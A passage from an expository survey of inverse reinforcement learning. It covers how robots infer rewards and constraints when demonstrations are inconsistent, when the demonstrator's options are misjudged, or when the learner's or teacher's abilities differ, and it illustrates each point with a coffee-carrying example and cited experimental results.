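A single person's demonstrations can conflict for the same reasons as a group's. Sometimes her circumstances have changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) gives the example of a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and switches routes when a toll takes effect. The model uses a different reward for each part of the trip because none of its rewards fits the whole trip. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) applies the grouping idea to single steps. It assumes that each action follows one of K rewards, and trains a network to predict which one from the current situation.

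Sometimes the trade-offs themselves are inconsistent. Suppose route A has a clearance of 3 and takes 30 seconds, B has 2 and takes 20, and C has 1 and takes 10. The demonstrator ignores small differences in clearance, so she picks B over A and C over B for speed. The difference in clearance between A and C is too large to ignore, so she picks A. No reward can rank C above B, B above A and A above C. Because each route wins one comparison and loses one, the best Boltzmann fit gives all three the same reward, and the learner again infers indifference from firm choices.

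Three people with consistent preferences can produce a cycle when their choices are pooled. If their rankings are C-B-A, B-A-C and A-C-B, then a majority of two to one prefers C to B, B to A and A to C. Without a record of who made each choice, the learner can't distinguish one inconsistent person from three people who disagree.

Somebody has to pick a rule for the three people. The single demonstrator can choose for herself if the learner shows her all three routes together and asks which she wants. Her answer may still change when a fourth route appears. If it does, asking her before each trip would be safer than fixing one reward for every trip.

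## What if the person could not demonstrate what they wanted?

The demonstrator with the simple joystick can't help spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. What a learner infers from this depends on his choice set, C, because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over every trajectory he could have produced.

Suppose trajectories differ only in how much coffee they spill: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. The learner thinks he is equally likely to want to keep the coffee in the cup or to pour it out. Under either goal the reward runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and β is 5. He spills three quarters. The learner's conclusion depends on its list:

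| What the learner thinks he could have spilled | Odds after one demonstration |
|---|---|
| Three quarters or all (correct) | 3.5 to 1 that he wants to keep the coffee |
| Half, three quarters or all | Even |
| Any of the five amounts | 12 to 1 that he wants to pour it out |
| Anything up to three quarters | 43 to 1 that he wants to pour it out |
| Only three quarters | Even |

Most methods use the third list, because they assume that a person can produce any trajectory the robot can. After three such demonstrations, the odds that he wants to pour the coffee out are about 1,800 to 1.

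### Which wrong lists do the most harm?

If the person does something that isn't on the learner's list of options, the list is obviously wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the learner should fall back on some safe behaviour. They studied the errors that are harder to notice, and sorted them by whether the learner's list leaves out some of the person's options, adds options she doesn't have, or both, and by whether the best option across both lists was available to her.

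The experiments tested each kind of error on four simulated grids with lava, a goal and a penalty for each step, using 24 random pairs of lists per class. Regret is how much less reward the learner gets than one with the correct list, so negative regret means the wrong list helped.

| Class | Error in the learner's list | Could she choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | Yes | 0.04 |
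| A2 | Adds options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because if the learner only leaves options out, the best option on either list must be one of hers. The median regret was zero in every class, so the errors often made no difference to what the learner did. B3 has a high average regret because of a few very bad runs, one of which accounts for half of it.

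In a B3 error, the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. This happens in the fourth row of the table for the coffee example, where the learner adds the trajectories that spill less and leaves out the one that spills everything, so it infers the opposite of the truth. With a B2 error, the list still contains everything the person could have done, including any worse options she turned down.

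Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average. Suppose we draw two lists at random and flip a fair coin to decide which one the person has and which one the learner assumes she has. Suppose also that she would make the same choice from either list. Write R(X) for the reward that the learner earns if it interprets her choice using list X. If she has list X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is R(X) − R(Y). If we swap the lists, it is R(Y) − R(X). Both cases are equally likely, so the expected regret is zero. Swapping the lists turns an A1 error into an A2 error, which is why the figures for those classes are exact opposites. But the theorem does not apply when an engineer's errors all go the same way, for example because she always assumes that people can do anything.

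Their last experiment used a more realistic error. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the task, so she considered only trajectories that finished there. The learner's list had one more trajectory, which avoided the lava completely but never reached the goal. She demonstrated a long route through some lava, and the learner assumed she had considered and rejected the lava-free trajectory. The regret was 0.666, and the learner's belief was also too uncertain, with an entropy change of −0.614. The experiment used only one hand-built grid, so it shows that a single extra option can seriously mislead the learner, but not how often this would happen.

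### Is it safer to overestimate or underestimate people?

Jonnavittula and Losey argue that a learner should err towards underestimating what people can do. For their proofs, they assume that the demonstrator always picks the best trajectory he can produce and that no two trajectories are equally good, so each demonstration either fits a reward or rules it out.

If the learner leaves out some of the person's options, his choice is still the best of those that remain, so the learner never rules out his true reward. At worst, the list contains only the demonstration, so every reward fits and the learner learns nothing. If the learner adds options the person doesn't have, one of them may be better by his standards. The learner then rules out his true reward and can become certain of a wrong one. For example, with all five amounts on the list, it would conclude that he wanted to spill exactly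 three quarters of the coffee.

Freedman and colleagues recommend a large list instead, because it makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. In their simulations, learners with too many options tended to be underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey, however, prove that such learners are overconfident.

The disagreement about confidence comes from the assumption of perfect rationality. If people never make mistakes, an extra option can only rule rewards out. In the Boltzmann model, an extra option makes the person's choice less likely under every reward, but by different amounts, so it can also make two rewards closer to equally likely. In the table for the coffee example, adding the option of spilling half moves the learner from odds of 3.5 to 1 to even odds, and adding two more options makes it confident in the wrong reward.

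The disagreement about which way to err depends largely on whether the person could have shown the best option. If she could, adding options is an A2 error, which helped slightly on average. If she couldn't, adding options is a B2 error, which had a mean regret of 0.228, and leaving options out is always an A1 error, which had a mean regret of 0.04. Freedman and colleagues' own figures therefore tend to favour underestimating the options of people like the coffee spiller, although individual runs varied so much that the gap could be due to chance.

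### Imagining clumsier demonstrations

A cautious learner could wait for the person to reveal his choice set, and put only what he has demonstrated on the list. But someone who is trying to teach a task well rarely shows his worst options. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Jonnavittula and Losey prove that the chance of seeing a particular worst trajectory within N demonstrations is at most

1 − [(|C| − 2 + exp(β)) / (|C| − 1 + exp(β))]ᴺ,

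where |C| is the number of trajectories he can produce. In their example, he can only tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that he has flipped the cup is at most 29%. It would take at least 343 demonstrations to reach 90%.

Their method generates the alternatives instead. It starts with the demonstrations and adds three kinds of variation that the person could probably have produced:

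- **Noisier.** The learner bends the trajectory slightly at random, as if he had pushed the joystick the wrong way for a moment.
- **Sparser.** It looks for a similar trajectory that needs less joystick input, by minimising the difference from the demonstration plus a penalty on the total input.
- **More consistent.** It does the same with a penalty on changes in the input, as if he had held the joystick steady instead of constantly adjusting it.

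The learner then applies Bayes' theorem as usual, with this list in the denominator. If the variations spill more coffee than the demonstrations did, the learner infers that he was trying to keep the coffee in the cup.

In the study with ten students, each person gave three to five demonstrations of three deliberately difficult tasks: carrying the tilting cup, reaching a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, and stacking a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. The researchers compared the method with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and with a version that used only the noisy variations. The full method had the lowest error in the inferred weights and the lowest regret, and participants rated it significantly higher than the alternatives. But the tasks prevented everyone from demonstrating what they wanted, so the study doesn't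 show how the method handles demonstrations from people who can.

### What if the person is more skilled than that?

Suppose a skilled demonstrator tips a quarter of the coffee out of an overfull cup, though she could have spilled none. If the learner knows she could have spilled none, then after five such trips the odds are about 200 to 1 that she wants a quarter gone rather than all of it kept (again with β = 5). If the learner assumes that a quarter was the least she could spill, both goals explain her trips equally well, and the odds stay even however many trips she makes. Underestimating a demonstrator's skill does the most harm when she is an expert, because experts can show a robot the most.

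Underestimating the person's options can also mislead the learner when people aren't perfectly rational. Economists, who use the same formula, often shorten very long lists of options. Guevara (2022) uses a result by McFadden (1978) to explain when this is harmless, in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*. A researcher can keep the option that the person chose, add a few others at random with equal probability, and still get the right weights with enough data. But the formula generally needs a correction if the probability of drawing a given shortened list depends on which of its options the person chose.

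Jonnavittula and Losey's lists depend on what the person chose, since the learner builds them from clumsier versions of it. Suppose a demonstrator doesn't care whether the cup leans. She keeps it upright on half her trips and leans it by one notch on the rest. For each trip, the learner adds a variation that leans one notch further. Her trips average half a notch, but the full list of trips and variations averages a whole notch, so the learner fits a weight of −1.1 to leaning (with β = 1). It wrongly infers that she dislikes leaning, and more trips make it more certain. The guarantee that the learner at worst learns nothing from a short list doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone has a single best option and always takes it.

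A learner can also avoid specifying exactly which options the person had. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that each person had at least some minimum number of options. If there are five possible options and she had at least two of them, her choice could be any of the five except the worst. The spilled coffee is then compatible with wanting to keep it and with wanting to pour it out, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. If the learner instead assumes she had at least three options, it infers that her choice was one of the three best and wrongly rules out that she wanted to keep the coffee.

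Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to households choosing the excess on their car insurance, the part of a claim they pay themselves. The model could explain the households' choices only if more than three in four had considered just some of the available amounts. Once the analysis allowed for this, low levels of risk aversion could explain the data. Earlier studies had often reported implausibly high levels, perhaps partly because they assumed that people had rejected options they never considered.

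### Finding out what people can do

The learner can sometimes measure a person's ability separately from their preferences. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) defines ability as the probability that an attempted action succeeds, and its robot counts successes and failures for each action. Suppose the robot starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for lifting a heavy mug. After a person drops the mug three times and lifts it once, the robot estimates her chance of success at 2 in 6. If she then reaches for a plastic cup, the robot has less reason to think she prefers plastic.

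Lee and colleagues tested this with 28 people who each shared a shopping task with a robot. Only the person knew the shopping list, and neither partner could pick up every item. Teams earned more when the robot modelled both partners' abilities. But the robot has to see what the person attempted as well as what happened, so the counts don't help with options they never try.

In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer a robot's physical limits from tasks with a known goal. A helper robot watches a faulty robot carry an object with a partner, then takes the partner's place on a new task. The faulty robot's movements alone are ambiguous, because an action it doesn't take may be impossible or just unnecessary, so the helper also looks at how the partner compensates. For each possible limit, it calculates how likely both robots' actions would be. In three simulated carrying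 tasks, this worked almost as well as telling the helper the true limits.

A reward learner could learn its choice set in a similar way if it first watched a person do tasks with known goals. But Ye and colleagues' robots followed the behavioural model that the helper assumed, and people won't follow it as closely.

### When the robot has better controls than the person

A skilled person may also have to use poor controls. Some joysticks move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so even an expert's demonstrations are slow and jerky. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, assume that such a person reaches the right goal and does so as well as the controls allow. All her demonstrations may be about equally good, which leaves little for a ranking method to compare. Their method instead rewards progress towards the goal:

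1. **Score progress.** A demonstrated state that is k steps from the end gets a score of δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1. A neural network learns to predict these scores, and the reward for each move is the increase in the score. The demonstrator's actions play no part, so the robot can move in ways that the joystick didn't allow.
2. **Estimate confidence.** The learner runs the network several times with random parts switched off. If the predictions for a new state vary no more than those for demonstrated states do, the learner trusts them.
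3. **Interpolate.** When the robot goes from one trusted state to another through unfamiliar ones, the learner fills in the scores between them.

The robot practises with these rewards, and the learner repeats the steps as it explores. At first it scores most unfamiliar states zero, then gradually relies more on the interpolated scores.

Suppose δ is 0.95 and the robot leaves the demonstrated route 30 steps from the goal, where the score is 0.21. It takes a diagonal shortcut and rejoins the route ten moves later, 10 steps from the goal, where the score is 0.60. The state halfway along the shortcut scores 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. An earlier progress-based method pushed the scores of all unfamiliar states towards zero, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts.

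In a simulated grid, the demonstrator could move in only four directions and took 32 steps. With the new method, the learner could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24. None of the other methods beat the demonstrator. In a maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only gently, the demonstrations averaged 264 steps. The earlier progress-based method took 113 steps and the new method took about 100, so most of the improvement came from rewarding progress rather than from interpolation.

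A policy that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up a cube with a real robot arm, and the new policy took 12. The new policy was therefore about eight times faster, although the figure in the abstract is ten. The task was simple, with the cube in one of three fixed positions, and the robot had learned it in simulation from 550 demonstrations.

The method needs a clear end state, and it attributes every delay to the controls. That may be right for picking up a cube, but a person carrying coffee may take a longer route on purpose to keep the cup away from a laptop. If the robot finds a shortcut over the keyboard, the interpolated scores will reward it. The learner would need separate evidence that the detour was deliberate, such as seeing the same person take a direct route with an empty cup.

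### Goals behind failed plans

Sometimes a person is physically able to reach her goal but doesn't think of a plan that works. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) gives the example of someone in a maze who wants a blue gem behind locked doors. Each key works only once. She uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to the gem, when she should have collected two other keys first, and now she can't reach it. Her choice is hard to explain if the learner assumes she plans well, because a good planner who wanted the blue gem wouldn't have wasted the key.

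In this model, people search for a plan only up to some limit, carry out the most promising partial plan they have found, and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly random. The person therefore never found the plan that would have worked, so they couldn't choose it.

The learner starts with many guesses, each of which pairs a possible goal with a partial plan. After every observed move, it does the following:

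1. Extend a guess's plan only if the plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
2. Give more weight to guesses that predicted the move.
3. When a few guesses have most of the weight, drop the weakest and copy the strongest. Sometimes try a different goal or replan from around the point where a guess went wrong.

Unlike the methods that learn from labelled failures, it doesn't need anyone to say that the attempt failed. It also doesn't have to work out the best policy for every possible goal in advance.

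Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten trips through such mazes, six of which were inefficient or failed, and asked them to guess the goal during each trip. The model's guesses correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. On one trip, the traveller turned back to fetch a second key. People and the model switched to the right goal, but the Boltzmann learner kept the wrong one because it treats undoing earlier moves as fairly likely noise.

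That comparison measures agreement with people, who can be wrong too. In a separate test, five people played the traveller. Three quarters of the way through each trip, the model's top guess was correct 79% of the time in the mazes, with three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task with five. The model had no special information about how these people planned. However, it always chose from a short list of goals, which real observers rarely have.

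*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds two kinds of mistake to a model that already includes planning failures: confusing the goal with a similar one, and occasionally doing something unplanned. With each addition, more behaviour can be explained as a mistake, so the same actions rule out fewer goals. For example, someone who walks past a gem may not want it, or she may have forgotten which gem she came for.

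## What if the learner cannot do everything that was shown?

Suppose a skilled demonstrator carries the coffee well clear of the laptop and keeps the cup upright. The robot learning from her has fewer joints and must tilt the cup to keep it that far from the laptop. If we score clearance and uprightness from 0 to 1, she scores (1, 1). The robot can score 1 on either, but its two scores add up to at most 1.2 on any trip.

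We can plot each policy's feature expectations as a point on a map, with clearance on one axis and uprightness on the other. If the robot can reach two points, it can also reach every point on the straight line between them by picking one of the two policies at random before each trip. The reachable region is therefore convex, with no dents or holes. Here it is a square with one corner cut off, and the demonstration is at the missing corner.

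A learner that matches features as closely as it can will choose the nearest reachable point, (0.6, 0.6). If the demonstrator gives clearance a weight of 3 and uprightness a weight of 1, this point is worth 2.4 to her. The point (1, 0.2), where the robot stays fully clear of the laptop but lets the cup lean, is also reachable and would be worth 3.2.

The halfway point is a reasonable choice for a learner that knows only that both features are good. If the weights sum to 1, it is worth at most 0.4 less than the best reachable point, whereas (1, 0.2) falls 0.8 short if she cares only about uprightness. But the nearest point depends on the units. If we score clearance from 0 to 2 instead, the nearest point becomes (0.84, 0.36) on the original scale, which is worth 2.88, so the robot behaves differently even though her preferences are the same.

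### Why a perfect demonstration hides the trade-off

The weights that a learner infers here may describe the robot's limits instead of the person's goals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks the weights that put the demonstrator ahead of the robot's policies by the widest margin. Those weights point from the robot's (0.6, 0.6) to the demonstrator's (1, 1), so they are equal whatever she cares about. A maximum entropy learner that calculates expected features from the robot's own trips keeps raising both weights and never converges, because the demonstrated features always exceed the expected ones.

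It makes more sense to ask what the demonstrator could have done. She could reach (1, 1), which is the best result under any positive weights. Her demonstrations therefore show that she wants both features, but not which one the robot should give up. Additional perfect demonstrations won't help, because she never has to choose between the features. Her random mistakes might hint at which one matters more to her, but only if she finds both equally easy to control.

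She would reveal more if she also had to choose between clearance and uprightness. Suppose she uses an arm with the same limits as the robot's and picks (1, 0.2). Clearance must then matter to her at least as much as uprightness. To find out how much more, we can vary how much uprightness she must give up for each unit of clearance. If she still favours clearance when she must give up two units, but not four, she weights it between two and four times as heavily as uprightness. The learner has to know about the arm's limits, or it may conclude that she wanted the cup to lean, as with the demonstrator who could not avoid spilling.

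Asking her directly is often easier. The robot can show her (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) and ask which she prefers. One reliable answer is enough here because the robot always loses one unit of uprightness for each unit of clearance it gains, so it only needs to know which weight is larger. If she rejects both and asks for (0.6, 0.6), a weighted sum probably doesn't describe what she wants, since the middle option can never have a higher weighted sum than both ends.

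### Teaching a less able learner

A teacher who understands the learner's limits can demonstrate something the learner can match. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues study this in *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) for learners with physical limits or preferences of their own, such as a vegetarian watching a demonstration of how to cook roast chicken. In one version, the learner picks the reachable point nearest to the demonstration. The teacher in our example should therefore show (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 1), which raises the learner's reward from 2.4 to 3.2. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the best adapted demonstration is never worse than the ideal one, because the teacher can always demonstrate the point the learner would have chosen anyway.

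If the teacher doesn't know the learner's limits, she can work them out from its responses. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose two ways to do this:

- **Narrowing the region.** The teacher shows (1, 1) and the learner responds with (0.6, 0.6). Because the reachable region is convex and this is its nearest point, the learner can't reach any point that totals more than 1.2. The teacher then shows the best point that remains, (1, 0.2).
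- **Taking small steps.** The teacher starts from the learner's latest point and moves in the direction of the true weights. From (0.6, 0.6) she might show (1, 0.73). The learner's nearest point is then (0.73, 0.47), which is worth 2.67, and further rounds bring it closer to 3.2.

They tested both on simulated grids where stars were worth 1, plus signs 0.9 and dots 0.2. The learner avoided certain markers, some of them next to the stars. The table shows its average reward on 10-by-10 grids.

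| Teacher | After three rounds | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows the region | 7.50 | 6.85 |
| Takes small steps | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Knows the limits | – | 7.62 |
| Ignores the limits | – | 3.94 |
| Assumes the strictest limits | – | 1.68 |

The narrowing method got worse in later rounds because the simulated learner found its nearest point only approximately, which misled the teacher about what the learner could do. Assuming the strictest limits worked worse than ignoring them, so underestimating a learner can also hurt results.

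In another test, the learner used maximum causal entropy and was penalized for each mismatch with the demonstrations. A learner that avoided the markers near stars scored 0.01 with a teacher who ignored this avoidance and 7.20 with one who adapted to it. The first teacher demonstrated how to collect stars, so the learner never found out that plus signs were nearly as good. The second score is nine tenths of the 8.00 that an unrestricted learner scored, as we would expect if the learner collected plus signs instead of stars.

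The reward this learner infers depends on which learner the demonstration was meant for. If a more capable robot watched the demonstration of (1, 0.2) and assumed that the teacher could have reached (1, 1), it would infer that she dislikes upright cups. The method also needs a teacher who knows her own weights well enough to work out the best compromise. All the teachers in these experiments were programs that had the true reward.

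### Ignoring demonstrations the robot can't follow

Often the demonstrations already exist and nobody can adapt them. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, consider an arm with seven working joints that places a book on a shelf, sometimes by going around the other books and sometimes by going over them. An arm with only three working joints can't go around, and it may hit the books if it tries. Their method gives less weight to demonstrations like these:

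1. Train the robot to follow each demonstrator's sequence of states as closely as its own body allows.
2. Add up the distances between each demonstration and the robot's attempt to get a total D. Later steps count for less, because one early deviation can throw off everything after it.
3. Give the demonstration a weight of exp(−(D − D_min)/σ), where D_min is the smallest total for any demonstration and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
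4. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, sampling from them in proportion to their weights.

With σ = 1, the easiest demonstration to follow has a weight of 1, and one whose total is 3 higher has a weight of 0.05.

On a simulated walking robot with very high friction on its feet, this method scored 3,144, compared with 261 for a standard method that imitated everything. On a swimming robot, the scores were 74 and 31. However, the researchers designed these tests so that imitating everything would fail, by taking 1,000 of the 1,100 demonstrations in each test from bodies quite unlike the learner's. An earlier method that also estimates feasibility was more competitive, and the new method's advantage over it on the swimmer and on a running robot could easily be due to chance.

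The method copies behaviour and doesn't infer the reward for the task. It assumes that all the demonstrators share a reward, and it can fail if they don't. Suppose one person demonstrates (1, 1), which the robot can't follow, and another, who doesn't care about the laptop, demonstrates (0.2, 1), which it can. The robot will copy the second person and get 1.6 under the first person's reward, less than it would get by stopping at (0.6, 0.6). By discounting the impossible demonstration, it also loses the best evidence that somebody wanted both features. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method only filters out demonstrations that are far from feasible, and doesn't solve how to learn from those that are nearly feasible.

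### Telling people what the robot can't do

A third option is to help people give demonstrations that the robot can follow. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, had people demonstrate tasks with a handheld gripper, which people tend to move too fast or too far for the robot. To detect this, the researchers trained two models on recordings of the robot's movements. One predicts the command needed to move the robot from one position to the next, and the other predicts where that command would actually take it. If the predicted position is far from the demonstrated one, the movement gets a low feasibility score.

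A screen showed people each finished demonstration, coloured by feasibility, and the handle vibrated during the movement when the score was very low. The learner also ignored individual steps that scored below 0.7, and whole demonstrations with ten or more such steps in a row.

Fifteen people took part, five for each kind of feedback. The table shows how often the robot succeeded after learning from them.

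| Feedback | Inserting a peg | Tracing a circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

The screen helped more with precise positioning, and the vibration helped more with controlling speed. But everyone demonstrated without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Filtering mattered little when the robot learned from all the demonstrations given with both kinds of feedback, because the success rate was already 88% on both tasks without filtering. When the robot learned from only the first half of those demonstrations, filtering raised the success rate from 32% to 76% on the peg task and from 36% to 64% on the circle task. Filtering therefore seems most useful while people are still learning what the robot can do.

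This method also copies behaviour without inferring a reward. Its feedback could still help a reward learner, because someone who knows the robot's limits has to decide what to give up. However, the feedback doesn't tell people how to correct a movement, so Takahashi and colleagues expect that people without robotics experience may need a lot of trial and error.

### Inferring rules from what people avoid

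Some requirements are more like rules than weights to be traded off. A demonstrator may want the robot never to carry coffee over the keyboard, however much time it would save. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is used to infer such rules. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the learner already has the reward and infers only the constraints.

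Suppose the known reward favours short trips, so the route over the keyboard earns 2, the close route 1 and the wide route 0. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts people will take these routes on 67%, 24% and 9% of trips. The demonstrator makes ten trips and never goes over the keyboard. If she had no rule against it, the chance of this would be about 1 in 57,000, so adding the rule to the model makes her demonstrations about 57,000 times as likely.

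Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for problems where actions have certain outcomes. For a set of constraints C, the probability of N demonstrations is

P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ξᵢ)) / Z(C)ᴺ,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over every trajectory that C allows. If C forbids any demonstration, the probability is zero. The best constraints therefore remove as much as possible from Z(C) without forbidding anything that people demonstrated.

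With no further restriction, the learner would forbid everything it hadn't seen. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time:

1. Calculate how likely a trip under the current constraints is to include each state, action and feature.
2. Set aside any that appear in a demonstration.
3. Forbid the most likely one that remains.
4. Repeat until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

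They prove that the constraints found this way always eliminate at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

On a simulated grid, the method found most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the goal would have moved that way, so the move's absence from the demonstrations wasn't surprising. Missing the ban could matter if the robot later had a goal in that direction. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, the method detected the obstacle but also forbade three free squares.

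*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to continuous movements. In its example, an expert takes a long route because a lion is sitting on the shorter bridge. The robot's simulator has no lion, but the robot can still infer that it should stay off the bridge. A neural network scores each state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). The robot finds a good policy under the current scores, and training then raises the scores for what the expert did and lowers those for what the robot did. A penalty discourages unnecessary constraints.

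They also tested whether less able robots could use the inferred constraints. A simulated four-legged robot learned to avoid a forbidden region, and the researchers gave its constraints to a copy with two disabled legs and to a much simpler robot. Both performed as well as an expert. Constraints from two competing methods also kept the new robots out of the forbidden region, but ruled out so much else that the robots did worse at their tasks than robots with no constraints.

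### One slip over the keyboard

These methods rely on demonstrators never breaking the rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states this assumption for Scobee and Sastry's method. Suppose that after 99 careful trips, the demonstrator's sleeve catches the joystick and the arm passes over the keyboard. A rule against passing over the keyboard would give that trip, and therefore the whole set of demonstrations, a probability of zero, so the learner has to drop the rule. If it then plans for the known reward, it will take the keyboard route every time, because that is the shortest route anyone has shown. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that a single violation prevents their method from learning a constraint, and leave this problem to future work.

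The simplest fix is to assume that people occasionally break their own rules. With a violation rate of 1%, the 100 trips are more than 10⁴⁴ times as likely as they would be with no rule. Researchers often express this as a soft constraint, in which each forbidden action has a cost and the average total cost must stay within a budget. If going over the keyboard costs 1, a budget of 0.01 allows it on one trip in a hundred, and a budget of zero forbids it entirely. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) and *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav and colleagues, 2022) both aim to learn soft constraints.

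The learner can also turn the rule into a penalty that it subtracts from the reward. In this example, a learner that assumes a penalty of 5.3 for crossing the keyboard would also expect the demonstrator to cross on 1% of trips, so her demonstrations fit a penalty of 5.3 and a budget of 0.01 equally well. The two lead to different behavior when more is at stake. Suppose an urgent delivery makes the keyboard route worth 8 instead of 2. After the penalty, it is still worth 2.7, more than the close route's 1, so a robot that plans with the penalty will carry the coffee over the keyboard. A robot with the budget will still cross on at most 1% of trips. To find out which is right, the learner needs to see what the demonstrator does when following the rule means giving up a lot of reward.

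### When the rules can't all be met

Rules inferred from one person's demonstrations are consistent in the setting where she gave them, because each demonstration satisfies them all. They may conflict when a less able robot has to follow them, or when the learner combines rules from different people. Suppose the learner infers that clearance and uprightness must each be at least 0.7. The demonstrator scored 1 on both, but the robot's two scores can add up to at most 1.2. Satisfying both rules requires a total of at least 1.4, so the robot can satisfy either one but not both.

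Allowing a small violation rate doesn't help here, though it is a good way to handle accidents in the demonstrations. The robot breaks at least one rule on every trip, so its two violation rates must add up to at least 100%, and a limit of 1% on each is as impossible to meet as a limit of zero. Anwar and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their network never gives any action a score of exactly 1, so every action has some cost and no policy would meet a budget of zero. A very small budget was enough because the costs of permitted actions could be tiny.

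Turning the rules into penalties always gives an answer. If the penalty is 3 for each unit of missing clearance and 1 for each unit of missing uprightness, the learner will choose (0.7, 0.5), with a total penalty of 0.2, over (0.5, 0.7), with a total of 0.6. But the relative size of the penalties is the same trade-off that the perfect demonstrations failed to reveal. If the learner sets them equal for lack of better information, it will be indifferent between the two options. To learn the trade-off, it needs to ask, or to see demonstrations from someone who also couldn't satisfy both rules.

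When the learner isn't sure which rules are real, it can instead try to satisfy as many of the likely ones as possible. In *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Ankit Shah and colleagues (2019) describe tasks with formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements about order and timing, such as putting down the plate before the bowl. The learner assigns a probability to each formula. The method then converts the planning problem into an equivalent Markov decision process, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a policy. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives the example of setting a table when one formula has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.7. The behaviour that best fits these beliefs is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

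Shah and colleagues offer four criteria for satisfying such a belief, since there is no single right definition. The choice of criterion can change what the robot does. Suppose exactly one of three rules is real, with probabilities of 40% for the clearance rule, 35% for the uprightness rule, and 25% for a rule about arriving quickly. The robot can satisfy either the clearance rule alone or the other two together. If it follows the most likely rule, it stays clear of the laptop. If it maximises its chance of satisfying the real rule, it keeps the cup upright and hurries, which raises that chance to 60%.

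However, the probability of a rule doesn't measure how much harm breaking it would do. If the robot is 70% sure that the cup must stay upright and 30% sure that the cup must stay away from the keyboard, and it can't do both, it will keep the cup upright and risk the laptop. To recognize that this may be the wrong choice, it would also need an estimate of the harm from breaking each rule. If it is certain of both rules, their probabilities are equal and can't determine which one it should follow.
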